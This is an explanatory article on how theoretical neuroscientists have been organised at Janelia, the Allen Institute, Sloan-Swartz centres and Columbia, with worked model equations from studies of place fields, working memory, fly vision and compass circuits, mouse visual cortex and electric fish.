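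The modelling had to explain how a synapse could change several seconds after its input had ended. Aaron Milstein wrote the simulation, according to ModelDB's *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, the entry for the paper in an archive of neural models. Romani was another of the five authors. In the model, each input leaves a chemical trace L at its own synapse, and a plateau sends a second signal G through the cell. The synapse gets stronger in proportion to the overlap between them:

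Δw ∝ ∫ L(t) G(t) dt

The trace at the synapse fades with a time constant of about 1.2 seconds, and the plateau's signal fades with a time constant of about 0.45 seconds. If both signals start at full strength (a simplification, since in the model they take a fraction of a second to build up), an input that arrives one second before the plateau gets e^(−1/1.2), or about 43%, of the maximum change. An input that arrives one second after the plateau gets about 11%, so the field lies mostly before the place where the plateau occurred. Milstein also tried signals that fade in a tenth of a second, but that version didn't reproduce the recordings.

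The team then looked for the same rule in slices of hippocampus. They stimulated a cell's inputs, produced a plateau up to about three seconds earlier or later, and repeated the pairing only five times. When the two coincided, the inputs became about 3.1 times as strong. When the input came first, the extra strength shrank as the gap grew, with a time constant of 1.31 seconds. For a gap of 0.75 seconds, this gives 1 + 2.1 × e^(−0.75/1.31), or about 2.2 times the original strength, and the cells tested at that gap averaged 2.16.

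Later studies support the discovery. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single cells at chosen places in virtual reality, and the cells went on to represent those places. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* describes silent cells that acquired place fields in a single lap while mice were learning. Magee, who was senior author on the 2017 paper, continued to work with Milstein and Romani. In *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021) reported that the same process can reshape existing fields.

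The model is less well confirmed than the finding. Milstein and his colleagues adjusted it to fit recordings they already had, and nobody had identified the two signals. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* notes that researchers have replicated this form of plasticity many times but its biological mechanism is still unclear. The idea of a lasting trace at the synapse was much older than the experiment. Bittner and colleagues cited earlier theory for it, including a 2001 textbook that Dayan co-wrote while at the Gatsby Unit. The experimenters made the discovery here, and the model showed that a simple pair of slow signals would be enough to explain it.

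The paper also acknowledges a US government grant, and Janelia does not accept such grants. The money presumably came through an outside partner, since Milstein had a second affiliation and ModelDB lists a Stanford address for him.

### Pushing a memory off course

The hippocampus project used modelling to explain a surprising result, but Hidehiko Inagaki, Karel Svoboda and their colleagues began with competing theories and designed an experiment to choose between them. They wanted to know how the brain remembers a decision for a few seconds. An input usually affects a neuron for only about 20 milliseconds (Simons Foundation, *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory*, 2019), yet some neurons stay active for as long as an animal holds a plan in mind.

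One possibility was that each neuron changes its internal state so that it keeps firing by itself. Another was that neurons keep each other active in an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network returns to after a small disturbance. Attractors can be discrete, like separate valleys that a ball can roll into, or continuous, like flat ground where the ball stays wherever it is put.

A small equation shows how the two kinds differ. Let x stand for the activity of the network, with +1 meaning "lick right" and −1 "lick left". This is much simpler than a real network model:

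dx/dt = x − x³

At +1 and −1 the right-hand side is zero, so the activity stays there. If something pushes x from 1 down to 0.4, dx/dt is 0.4 − 0.064 = 0.336, which is positive, so x rises back to 1. If the push takes x to −0.2, dx/dt is −0.192, so x continues to −1 and the animal should make the wrong choice. On flat ground dx/dt is zero everywhere, so x would stay at 0.4 or −0.2, and small random pushes would add up.

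Inagaki and colleagues trained mice to wait after a sound that told them whether to lick left or right, and then lick. They recorded from the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area near the front of the brain. When they measured voltages inside single neurons and injected current, they found that the cells' internal dynamics did not slow during the delay and that there were no extra bursts of spikes, which was evidence against the idea that individual neurons hold the memory by themselves.

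They then compared trials. On flat ground, random pushes should make the activity differ more and more from trial to trial, but the differences shrank. Finally, the team disturbed the activity by shining light on neurons they had made light-sensitive. The activity usually returned to the pattern for left or right. Occasionally it moved to the opposite one, and then the mouse licked the wrong way. The team's network model with two discrete attractors reproduced many of these observations.

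This is better evidence for a theory than a good fit to old data, because the activity could have stayed where the light pushed it. The wrong licks matter most because they connect the pattern of activity to what the mouse did, which recordings alone could not have shown. But the mice had only two possible actions, and training on such a task might produce two stable patterns, so the experiment does not show that the same area would use discrete patterns to remember, say, one of many directions.

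Other parts of the brain may work differently. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd, Nair and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of a continuous attractor in the hypothalamus of male mice during aggression. The team came from the California Institute of Technology and Stanford, so this kind of exchange between modelling and experiment does not require Janelia's arrangements.

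### A fly's vision from its wiring

Janelia has worked for years to map the fly brain. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, but not the electrical properties of each cell or the strength of each synapse, so two circuits with the same wiring can behave differently. Theorists therefore disagreed about how much a connectome could reveal about what a brain does.

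Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added one more piece of information, the job that the circuit performs. The team included Turaga and others at Janelia, as well as researchers in Tübingen, Germany. They built a simulation of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron follows an extended version of the resting-cell equation:

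τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + V_rest,ᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(0, Vⱼ)

The sum adds the input from every neuron j that connects to neuron i, and cells that detect light also receive the image. The weight wᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, multiplied by the strength of one synapse and by a sign, which is plus for excitation and minus for inhibition. The strength of one synapse is the same for all connections between the same two cell types, so ten synapses are twice as strong as five.

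All neurons of a type share the same time constant and resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share the same strength per synapse. That leaves 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million.

They found the 734 numbers by training. They fed video clips to the simulated fly, and a second, smaller network estimated from the simulated neurons' activity how everything in the image was moving. A standard deep-learning method adjusted the numbers to reduce the error in these estimates. The smaller network received only one instant of activity at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the simulated neurons had to compare the present with the past. They used no recordings from real neurons in the training.

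The team repeated this 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best models with recordings from 26 published studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Experiments had already established which of the two each of 32 cell types responds to. The best model predicted 30 of them correctly, and the median prediction across the models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that two well-known families of cells, T4 and T5, detect motion in particular directions, and they showed no such preference in the cells that feed into T4 and T5.

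Lappalainen and colleagues tested which parts of the model produced this success. When they kept the wiring and gave the 734 unknowns random values, the simulation still predicted well which cells prefer brightening and which prefer darkening, so the score of 32 out of 32 is mostly evidence for the wiring and the signs of the connections. But the random version predicted responses to the direction of motion badly, as did trained models that had only the connections between cell types rather than between individual cells.

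Even after training, the 50 models disagreed about some cells. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in a real fly. Some of the models got this right, others made the cell prefer downward motion, and a third group gave it no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct group's error was less than half a percent below the next group's. One measurement from a living fly would show which group was right. It would also settle the behaviour of two other cell types, because the models that were right about the T4 cell were right about those as well.

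Many of the comparisons concern facts that fly researchers already knew, and the team chose motion detection partly because other scientists had studied it so thoroughly. The result is weaker evidence than a prediction made before anybody had looked, but stronger than an ordinary fit, because the researchers adjusted nothing to match the recordings. The models also predict things that nobody had measured, such as that a cell type named TmY3 detects motion by a route separate from T4 and T5, and an experiment on TmY3 would be a harder test.

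Janelia's computational groups also help make the maps. Romani, Saalfeld and Jan Funke, who all run computation and theory laboratories, co-wrote *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) with many others. Aljoscha Nern, who led that inventory, had earlier been one of Turaga's co-authors on the simulation. Theorists elsewhere have less say in what a connectome includes and have to wait until it is published to use it.

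### A compass with very few neurons

A fly also has a kind of compass. A bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and stays in place when the fly stops, even in the dark. Theorists had proposed such rings decades earlier, but they assumed that an accurate one needs very many neurons. They expected the bump in a small ring to slide towards a few favoured directions. The fly's ring has far fewer separate directions than the theory required.

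Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, all of them at Janelia, first looked for the expected errors. They imaged the compass neurons of flies walking on a ball in darkness. In several flies, the bump showed no sign of drifting to particular directions and followed even slow turns. The team then asked whether a small ring could do this in principle. Their model sets the connection between neurons j and k by the difference between their preferred directions:

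W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

J_I is a general inhibition, and J_E sets how strongly neurons with similar directions excite each other. For most values of J_E, the energy landscape is uneven. Noorman and colleagues proved that in a ring of N neurons, exactly N − 3 values make it flat. With six neurons, those values are 12, 4 and 2.4. If J_E is 6 or 3, the bump of activity drifts. A small ring therefore works only with precise tuning, and it is more sensitive to noise than a large one. The mathematics shows that a fly could have an accurate compass with so few cells, but not that its brain is tuned this way.

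Any theorist could have done this derivation with a pencil and a computer, but the campus supplied the question and recordings good enough to show that the old assumption might be wrong.

### What the directors claimed in 2019

In their review after twelve years, Rubin and O'Shea said they had confirmed that putting toolmakers beside the people who need the tools greatly speeds up the development of reliable instruments and methods. Their figures are all about tools. The three papers on GCaMP, a family of proteins that make active neurons glow, had more than 3,600 citations, and 1,500 laboratories had received Janelia's fly lines for switching genes on in chosen cells.

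The directors wrote that theory is important for designing complex experiments and understanding new kinds of data, but they did not say that it went faster at Janelia. They also did not mention the hippocampus paper, which was two years old by then. Their review discusses how research is organised and hardly mentions any discovery about the brain, so the omission is not a judgement on the theorists. But the directors' claim about toolmakers is not evidence that theorists also benefit from sitting beside experimenters.

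Rubin and O'Shea also warned that unless managers push back, there is "a slow, steady drift toward a more conventional environment" in which people protect successful programmes and their own records and take fewer risks. They had found it hard to change people's working style after hiring, so Janelia tries to recruit people who already want to collaborate. Their main remedy for drift was the fifteen-year limit on research areas. Computation and theory were exempt, which gave theorists a more stable place on the campus but left them without the main protection against drift. Individual theorists still had fixed terms.

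### Half a billion dollars for AI

In 2024 HHMI announced that it would spend $500 million over ten years on AI@HHMI, a programme for AI in biology centred at Janelia. That averages $50 million a year, compared with an annual budget of $80 million for the entire campus when it opened.

HHMI wants AI systems to take part in every stage of research, which it calls "AI-in-the-Loop". The systems would help design experiments, run automated equipment and collect data suited to training further models. HHMI also wants models that can infer the principles behind the data. People at Janelia had been doing much of this for years, and Turaga's simulated fly already combined deep learning with a connectome. But Rubin and O'Shea had wanted theorists to do two of these jobs, designing experiments and finding principles.

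The programme may compete with theorists, but it also gives them colleagues. Its first call for proposals, which ran until October 2024, was open to Janelia's group leaders and to scientists HHMI funds at universities. HHMI pays for the chosen projects in full, and a new team of AI scientists, engineers and data scientists works on them at Janelia with the laboratories that proposed them. Saalfeld, as head of computation and theory, said the campus's particular strength was close collaboration among theorists, experimenters, computational scientists and engineers, who could build models and collect the data to test them.

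Janelia's page about its AI work now also lists eight of the ten computation and theory laboratories and the Theory Fellow programme. Magdalena Schneider, a former Theory Fellow, has become a machine-learning researcher at AI@HHMI.

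## What did theorists do inside the Allen Institute?

A theorist at Janelia who wants an experiment has to persuade the leader of one small laboratory, but at the Allen Institute in the 2010s, most experiments followed a plan for the whole organisation. Koch and Reid (2012), in *Observatories of the mind*, described a project to map the mouse brain and argued that it could unify neuroscience. They took the word "observatories" from astronomy, where many scientists share a telescope that none of them could build alone. In a talk, Koch (2013) used the example of a planned telescope with a 30-metre mirror.

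### One team among several

Koch's talk also listed the team leaders: Clay Reid for neural coding, Hongkui Zeng for cell types, Chinh Dang for technology and Michael Hawrylycz for "Modeling, Analysis & Theory". Theorists therefore had their own leader from the start, but theirs was one of four teams. An outside committee of nine scientists, including the theorist Larry Abbott, advised all four teams.

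According to Koch's *Brain Observatories* (2015), the institute grew from 160 staff in 2011 to 310 in 2015 and planned to reach 500 by 2021. GeekWire reported that by 2016 about 100 researchers were contributing to a single project, the Allen Brain Observatory. That is about half the number who worked in all of Janelia's laboratories.

A project of that size is slow to start and hard to change. *Brain-data goldmine could reveal how neurons compute* (Nature News, 2016) reports that the Observatory released its first recordings in July 2016, after four years of work. Its staff used the same instruments, procedures and pictures for every mouse so that they could compare thousands of cells across animals. A theorist who thought of a better picture halfway through could not simply add it, because the earlier mice had not seen it.

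### Sixty thousand cells and the textbook model

*Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) explains that the Observatory's team collected its data on vision without a specific hypothesis so that other people could use them for many purposes, including testing existing theories.

Textbooks describe many cells in the visual cortex as filters. In the simplest version, light at some points of the image excites the cell and light at others inhibits it. If s(x) is the brightness at point x and f(x) is the weight the cell gives to that point, the response is

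r = max(0, Σ f(x) s(x))

Neuroscientists call this a simple cell. A complex cell combines two filters, f₁ and f₂, whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

r = (Σ f₁(x) s(x))² + (Σ f₂(x) s(x))²

Suppose a striped pattern produces 5 in the first filter and 0 in the second (invented numbers). The complex cell's response is the sum of their squares, 25. If the stripes move sideways by a sixth of a cycle, the filters produce 2.5 and about 4.3, and the squares still add up to 25, while the simple cell's response falls from 5 to 2.5. A complex cell can therefore detect the tilt of the stripes wherever they are.

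Much of the evidence for these models came from experiments where researchers adjusted the picture to suit each cell, typically in one brain area at a time. They could easily leave out cells that never responded to such pictures. The Observatory's team instead recorded whatever cells were under the microscope. The mice had their heads held still but were free to run on a disk while they watched gratings, small spots, photographs and film clips. The main analysis covered nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice, in six visual areas and four layers of the cortex.

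A filter model predicts a cell's response to any image, so the team could test it on photographs and films as well as stripes. The researchers also grouped the cells by which kinds of image they responded to reliably, meaning in a similar way each time the image was repeated. Only about a tenth of the cells behaved as the textbook models predict, which Technology Networks reported under the headline *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought*. The largest group did not respond reliably to any of the images, and this group was bigger in areas further along the visual pathway.

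The headline is a little strong, because the figure of one in ten depends on choices made in the experiment. The microscope measured spikes indirectly, by detecting the glow of a protein that responds to calcium, and this method can miss isolated spikes. When scientists at the institute later compared it with electrode recordings, they found a larger share of responsive cells in the electrode recordings. The mice also had no reason to pay attention to the screen, and some cells may respond only to pictures that the mice weren't shown.

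Even so, the survey was a real test of the filter models, because they could have passed and the team had not picked cells to suit the models. It could not supply a replacement theory. Michael Buice, a theorist who helped lead the work, told Technology Networks that the team wanted to learn how the cortex computes, not to study vision in particular. He thinks the cortex may process different kinds of information in the same basic way, but recordings from the visual cortex alone cannot show whether it does.

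### Theorists who only downloaded the files

By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the microscope recordings or a later set made with electrodes. Their first authors came from 50 institutions. De Vries and colleagues report that many of these researchers never contacted the institute.

In one project, modellers simulated a network whose connections change with experience. Neurons with highly changeable connections were less consistent in what they responded to, and their activity followed that of the surrounding population more closely. This suggested that the two properties should go together in a real brain. The modellers checked the Observatory's existing recordings, which had not been made with this idea in mind, and found that cells more closely tied to the population did change their preferred direction more during an experiment.

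Another group asked why the visual system has two main routes, a ventral one associated with recognising objects and a dorsal one associated with movement. They trained two artificial networks with the same learning goal, one with a single pathway and the other with two parallel pathways. The single pathway came to resemble the mouse's ventral areas but not its dorsal ones. In the second network, one pathway came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. This supports the idea that a common learning goal can produce both routes if the anatomy allows it, though similar patterns of activity do not prove that the mouse learns in the same way.

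Some findings came from parts of the recordings that the institute had not planned to use. The electrodes had to go through the hippocampus to reach the thalamus, a deep structure that passes signals from the eyes to the cortex. Outside researchers therefore also got recordings from the hippocampus. Many hippocampal neurons responded to particular moments of a film, and these responses disappeared when the frames were shown in a random order, while cells in the visual cortex kept responding.

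Public data gave outside theorists much of what an embedded theorist has. But people inside the institute got the data earlier, could talk to whoever made a recording, and had some influence over what the institute would measure next. These advantages matter most for a model that needs many kinds of measurement at once.

### A piece of cortex at two levels of detail

Modellers at the institute built such a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, V1. Billeh, Cai and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2019 as *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*, and the full paper followed in 2020. All thirteen authors worked at the institute, including Joshua Siegle, who worked on the electrode recordings.

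The model has two versions. In the simpler one, each neuron is a point with a single voltage, which follows an extended form of the resting-cell equation. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the computer records a spike and resets the voltage. If the input would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts, the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest and the time constant is 20 milliseconds, the voltage reaches the threshold after 20 × ln(20/5), or about 28 milliseconds, so the cell fires about 36 times a second.

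The detailed version keeps the branching shape of real neurons, which the modellers took from reconstructions of individual cells. It divides each neuron into short segments with their own voltages. For a segment i in the middle of an unbranched stretch, a simplified equation is

C dVᵢ/dt = −g(Vᵢ − V_rest) + gₐ(Vᵢ₋₁ − Vᵢ) + gₐ(Vᵢ₊₁ − Vᵢ) + Iᵢ

C is the segment's capacity to store charge, g sets how fast charge leaks out, gₐ sets how easily charge flows to the neighbouring segments, and Iᵢ is the input. A signal that arrives at the tip of a branch gets weaker on its way to the cell body. A point neuron has no branches, so the only way to represent this is to weaken the connection.

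According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, input sources and targets. Because the wiring was identical, any difference in the two networks' behaviour had to come from how the modellers represented the cells and their inputs.

The model has 230,924 neurons in a cylinder with a radius of 845 micrometres. In the detailed version, only the central part, with a radius of 400 micrometres, contains detailed neurons, about 52,000 if the neurons are evenly spread. Point neurons surround this part so that the cells at its edge receive realistic input. A separate simulation of the thalamus turns any picture or film into signals for the cortex.

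The neurons belong to 17 classes. Four layers each have one excitatory class and three inhibitory ones, and the top layer has a single inhibitory class. There are 289 possible combinations of sending and receiving classes, and neuroscientists had not measured all of them. Billeh and colleagues combined results from many published studies with the institute's own surveys and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions.

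Measured wiring alone did not make the model behave like a cortex, so the modellers had to tune the strengths of the connections until cells in each class fired at realistic rates and were about as selective for direction of movement as real cells are. While doing so, they found rules about which classes should connect and how strongly, which they presented as hypotheses for experimenters to test. The model's match with recorded activity is partly a result of the tuning, and it does not confirm the rules, since other combinations of strengths might have worked equally well.

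After tuning, the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. An earlier institute model, with 45,000 neurons in one layer of V1, had also done reasonably well on many measurements when drastically simplified, although it depended heavily on rules that related the connection between two neurons to what they respond to. A theorist interested only in firing rates can apparently leave out the branches and use much less computing, but one who wants to know what happens in the branches still needs the detailed version.

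Billeh and colleagues released the model publicly, and researchers have used it in new studies. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (2024) examines how the cortex responds when the movement of a scene across the eye suddenly changes. In the simulation, some cells in the upper layers became more active and others less, depending on the balance between visual input and inhibition from nearby cells. Researchers can see every current that each neuron in the model receives, which no experimenter could record from a whole patch of cortex.

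The work continues as the institute collects new kinds of data. In *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, Herrera, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted point neurons to recordings that measure a cell's shape, electrical behaviour and gene activity together. The US National Institutes of Health has paid for some of the later modelling, according to *Bio-realistic multiscale modeling of cortical circuits*.

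### Asking for an experiment from outside

The Observatory used a fixed set of pictures, so its recordings could not answer every theorist's question. OpenScope, in which Allen staff run experiments that outsiders propose, lets a theorist choose new pictures. The institute's staff directory lists a project coordinator, a supervisor and a research associate who work on OpenScope, so an outside theorist does not have to train mice or hire anyone who can. The institute makes all the data public.

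One of the first projects tested the idea that the cortex constantly predicts what the eyes will see. The project came from a group that included Blake Richards and Joel Zylberberg, two computational neuroscientists who did not work at the institute. They focused on pyramidal neurons, the most common excitatory cells in the cortex. In these cells, signals that start in the eyes arrive mainly near the cell body, while signals from higher brain areas arrive mainly at the tips of long branches near the brain's surface. If the higher areas send predictions, a surprising picture should affect the two parts of the cell differently.

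Allen staff showed mice sequences of striped patches whose tilts followed a pattern, and occasionally a sequence broke it. They imaged neurons' cell bodies and distant branches over several days so the researchers could see how the responses changed as the mice became familiar with the sequences.

Many cells responded differently when the pattern broke. The group reported in 2024 that, over several days, the cell bodies became less sensitive to the surprises and the distant branches more sensitive. These opposite changes fit the idea that the two parts of a cell play different roles in learning to predict. But the general theory doesn't predict which part should become more sensitive, so the reverse result could have fit it too. Inagaki's experiment at Janelia was a harder test because the competing theories predicted different results.

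Through OpenScope, a theorist can get an experiment run without having a job at the institute. The theorist first has to win a competition, and the proposal has to suit the institute's existing instruments and procedures and be fairly complete before the experiment starts. A theorist at Janelia can look at the first week's results with the experimenter and suggest a change for the second, while an OpenScope user with a new idea may need a new proposal. The scheme works best for a theorist who already knows which measurement would answer the question.

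It may even give an outsider a team to work on their own question for a while, which a junior theorist inside the institute finds hard to get.

### Foraging mice and a studio

After the institute began to reorganise its brain research in 2021, some of its theorists moved into a new unit, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics. The unit has 13 groups, according to its *About* page. The theory and computation group's task is to connect the activity of neural circuits with computation and behaviour. Others cover behaviour, electrode recording, microscopy, anatomy and scientific computing.

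Existing theory influences some of the new unit's experiments more than it influenced the visual survey. Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Team Science Projects* cites the existence of good theories as one reason to study how mice forage. The best known of these is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. According to the theorem, an animal should leave a patch of food that is running out when the rate of reward there falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time.

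Suppose a mouse that stays in a patch for t seconds collects 10(1 − e^(−t/5)) drops of water (an invented formula). If the next patch is 5 seconds away, the mouse gets the most water per second by leaving after about 5.7 seconds. If the next patch is 20 seconds away, it should stay for about 9.7 seconds. An experimenter can change the distance, see whether the mouse adjusts, and look for neurons that track the falling rate of reward. This is a "why" model in the sense of Levenstein and colleagues, and here it helps experimenters design the task before they record any neurons.

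Other theorists at the institute still begin with its data. The CIBM Lab, a computational group, typically takes large datasets on cells' gene activity, shape or electrical behaviour, develops methods to analyse them and then theorises about what they imply. The group also studies how a brain determines which synapses to change when it learns.

Studio D3 brings together computational and theoretical biologists from across the Allen Institute. The name stands for "data-driven discovery", and its work covers cells and the immune system as well as the brain. The institute does not give a founding date for it, but one part, the Shanahan Fellowship, dates from March 2021. The institute and the University of Washington launched the fellowship for data scientists who want to work on the brain. The Allen Institute (2021) announced $9 million for its first five years and up to nine fellows, about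 $1 million each.

Buice, from the visual survey, is the studio's associate director. The other listed team members are Andrew Hickl, the institute's chief technology officer, the scientist David Wyrick and the programme manager Emily Borsom. Scott Linderman of Stanford and Eric Shea-Brown of the University of Washington have joined as affiliates. The institute expects affiliates to spend about 10% of their time on site, advising fellows and helping to guide projects.

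The studio also has its own fellowship, which takes up to three people a year. The institute accepts applications for autumn 2027 from 15 September to 1 December 2026. Fellows start on $111,100 a year. According to the Allen Institute, applicants need no training in biology, but they have to propose a project on a biological question. The institute does not hold fellows to their proposals.

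## What happened where the two designs were mixed?

The Allen Institute both employs and hosts its Studio D3 fellows. Other arrangements separate employing from hosting. From 1994, the Sloan-Swartz fellowships put theorists in experimental laboratories and paid them with foundation money. Columbia University's theorists share one space inside an experimental institute, and the Gatsby Unit moved into an experimental centre's building in 2015. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL), started in 2017, joined 22 laboratories through a single experiment without moving any of them.

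The table labels a feature "standalone" if it fits the pattern of a unit of theorists and "embedded" if it fits that of a theorist working for an experimental host.

| Feature | Sloan-Swartz fellowships | Columbia centre | Gatsby Unit since 2015 | International Brain Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Standalone: outside foundations | Mostly standalone: charities and government grants | Standalone: Gatsby Charitable Foundation | Mixed: Simons Foundation, for theorists and experimenters alike |
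| Who hires and promotes | Embedded: the host institution | Mixed: Columbia, partly with money meant for theorists | Mostly standalone: the unit, with some joint posts | Embedded: each member's own institution |
| Who chooses the problem | Mostly embedded: the fellow and the host laboratory | Mostly standalone: the theorists, often after seeing a colleague's data | Standalone: the unit | Mixed: the consortium |
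| Who controls the data | Embedded: the host laboratory | Embedded: the institute's experimental laboratories | Standalone: experimenters outside the unit | Mixed: the consortium, which then releases them |
| Where people sit | Embedded: in the laboratory | Mixed: together, inside an experimental institute | Mixed: together, inside an experimental centre | Embedded: in 22 separate laboratories |

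### Fellows with their own money

Charles Stevens, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, came up with the idea for the fellowships. He wanted to turn people trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science into theoretical neuroscientists. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science and engineering, divided $7 million over three years among centres at the Salk Institute, Brandeis University, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), New York University and the University of California, San Francisco, according to The Transmitter. The Los Angeles Times article *Brain-Study Center at Caltech Gets Funding* gives Caltech's grant as $1.4 million, a fifth of the $7 million, so each centre probably received an equal share of about $470,000 a year.

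The Sloan Foundation renewed the grants in 1997, but it rarely supports a project for more than a few years. One of its officers persuaded the engineer Jerome Swartz to take the programme on, and his foundation became a co-sponsor in 2000. The Swartz Foundation says it later added centres at six more institutions, including Harvard, Yale and Princeton. The programme ran for more than three decades before it closed, and paid for over 100 fellows across all its institutions, or roughly three a year.

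Some centres used the money to hire faculty, but most of it went to postdoctoral researchers from the physical sciences. Separate funding gave these researchers time to learn biology. Hiring a physicist from a biologist's own grant was risky, because the physicist might use up much of the money before producing anything. Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis centre, told The Transmitter that a scientist who pays a postdoc from a main grant needs someone who will be productive at once.

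Ann Kennedy, a theorist now at the Scripps Research Institute, saw the same thing as a fellow. She partly credits the fellowship for her post in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, because it let Anderson try things out without risking his own funds. Her funding also did not depend on an experimental grant, which she thinks gave fellows "a little room to breathe" and think abstractly.

The fellows still had limited freedom to choose their problems. Yale University expected its fellows to do theoretical work relevant to at least one affiliated laboratory, according to *Postdoctoral Swartz Fellowships in Theoretical and Computational Neuroscience*, its advertisement for posts starting in 2022. New York University went further by training all the students in its programme in experimental techniques as well as theory, according to NYU Center for Neural Science's *Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical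 Visual Neuroscience*. Brandeis University's *The Swartz Center for Theoretical Neuroscience* describes trainees who have themselves performed the experiments on which their theories are based.

A theorist who works only among experimenters has nobody nearby to check the mathematics. The programme dealt with this partly through a four-day summer meeting, which a different centre organised each year. Xiao-Jing Wang of New York University remembers debates there about the nature of working memory, which Inagaki and colleagues later investigated at Janelia.

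The Swartz Foundation lists several research themes that came out of the centres, including theories of short-term memory and "gain fields". In a gain field, one signal multiplies a neuron's response to another. In the equation for a neuron that responds to a tilted bar, for example, the direction of the animal's gaze might double the peak height, A, from 30 to 60 spikes a second and leave the preferred angle, θ₀, at 90°. The neuron then carries information about both the gaze and the bar, which later neurons can combine. The foundation counts these themes as successes but does not compare the fellows with similar theorists who had no fellowship.

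Paul Miller recalls that only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the programme began, whereas nearly every major research university now probably has a professor with those skills. The fellowships may have contributed to that growth, but recordings also became much larger over the same years, which would have raised demand for theorists anyway. Zador says he now rarely hears the old complaint that theorists have lost touch with data. His institution, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, had a Swartz centre, and everyone The Transmitter quotes on the programme's benefits either held one of its fellowships or works at an institution it funded.

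### Puzzling data down the corridor

Two scientists from the Sloan-Swartz centres started the Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Columbia in 2005. The Swartz Foundation's *Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Columbia University* records that Larry Abbott came from the Brandeis centre and Kenneth Miller from the one in San Francisco. Both had trained as physicists. In the Zuckerman Institute's *How Mathematicians and Physicists are Empowering Brain Science*, Miller recalls that having even two theorists in one place was a breakthrough at the time. The centre had six faculty members in 2020, according to a government grant record, and nine principal investigators by its twentieth anniversary. About 80 people now belong to it, including affiliated faculty from elsewhere in Columbia.

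The centre is part of an experimental institute, the Zuckerman Institute, but much of its money comes from outside. The Gatsby charity has supported neuroscience at Columbia since 2005. Its first grant helped the university recruit eight faculty members, only some of them theorists. Since 2014 it has given the theory centre rolling five-year funding, according to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Centre for Theoretical Neuroscience at Columbia University*, and in 2018 it added money to recruit two more faculty members there. Columbia's theorists, like the Gatsby Unit's, therefore have a funder that specifically wants to support theory, although Columbia employs them.

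The centre's students work in both theoretical and experimental groups. *Advanced Graduate Training Program in Theoretical Neuroscience*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes a scheme with places for four doctoral students. Where possible, each student has one adviser from the theory centre and another from an experimental laboratory, and a desk in each place. The programme also aims to train experimenters who can use theoretical methods.

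Nathaniel Sawtell, who runs an experimental laboratory at the institute, says he can take "my confusing data and my puzzles" to the theorists nearby, and that knowing they will help gives him the courage to try experiments whose results he may not understand. This benefit would not show up in a count of joint papers. However, his account appears on the institute's own anniversary page, where he would be unlikely to criticize the arrangement.

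Sawtell studies the elephantnose fish, which finds prey by sensing weak electric fields. The fish also produces electric pulses much stronger than the signals from prey. A part of its brain called the electrosensory lobe learns to predict the effect of each pulse and subtract it. To make the prediction, the lobe uses a copy of the command that triggers the pulse. About 90% of the connections that carry this copy through the circuit end on cells in a middle layer, which inhibit the output cells that send signals to the rest of the brain.

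A middle-layer cell that learned to cancel the pulse perfectly would stop responding to it, and so have no prediction to pass on. To resolve this problem, Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, examined the two kinds of spike that these cells fire. Broad spikes occur about once a second and drive learning. Narrow spikes occur about 50 times a second and make up most of what the cell transmits.

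The team, which included both Abbott and Sawtell, recorded from awake fish given a drug that stopped the electric pulse but not the command for it. They delivered an artificial pulse 4.5 milliseconds after each command. After more than an hour, most output cells no longer responded to the pulse, and neither did most cells' broad spikes, but the narrow spikes still responded strongly. This counts against an earlier suggestion that narrow spikes carry information about prey, because they could do that well only if the cell had first removed the effect of the fish's own pulse.

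Muller and colleagues explained the difference with a model of a cell that has two compartments. Sensory signals reach the cell in two ways: one input, I_both, affects both kinds of spike, and a larger one, I_broad, affects only the broad spikes. The copy of the command, I_copy, affects both kinds equally. Learning adjusts I_copy until the total drive to the broad spikes stays at a constant value, C:

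I_both + I_broad + I_copy = C

The narrow spikes do not receive I_broad, so what drives them is

I_both + I_copy = C − I_broad

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 10 and the pulse makes I_both equal to 1 and I_broad equal to −4. Learning raises I_copy to 13. The broad spikes then receive 1 − 4 + 13 = 10, as if there had been no pulse, while the narrow spikes receive 1 + 13 = 14, 4 more than usual. The cell passes the extra activity on as inhibition. If it connects to an output cell that the pulse would excite, the inhibition can cancel the excitation. The cell can therefore learn and transmit at the same time.

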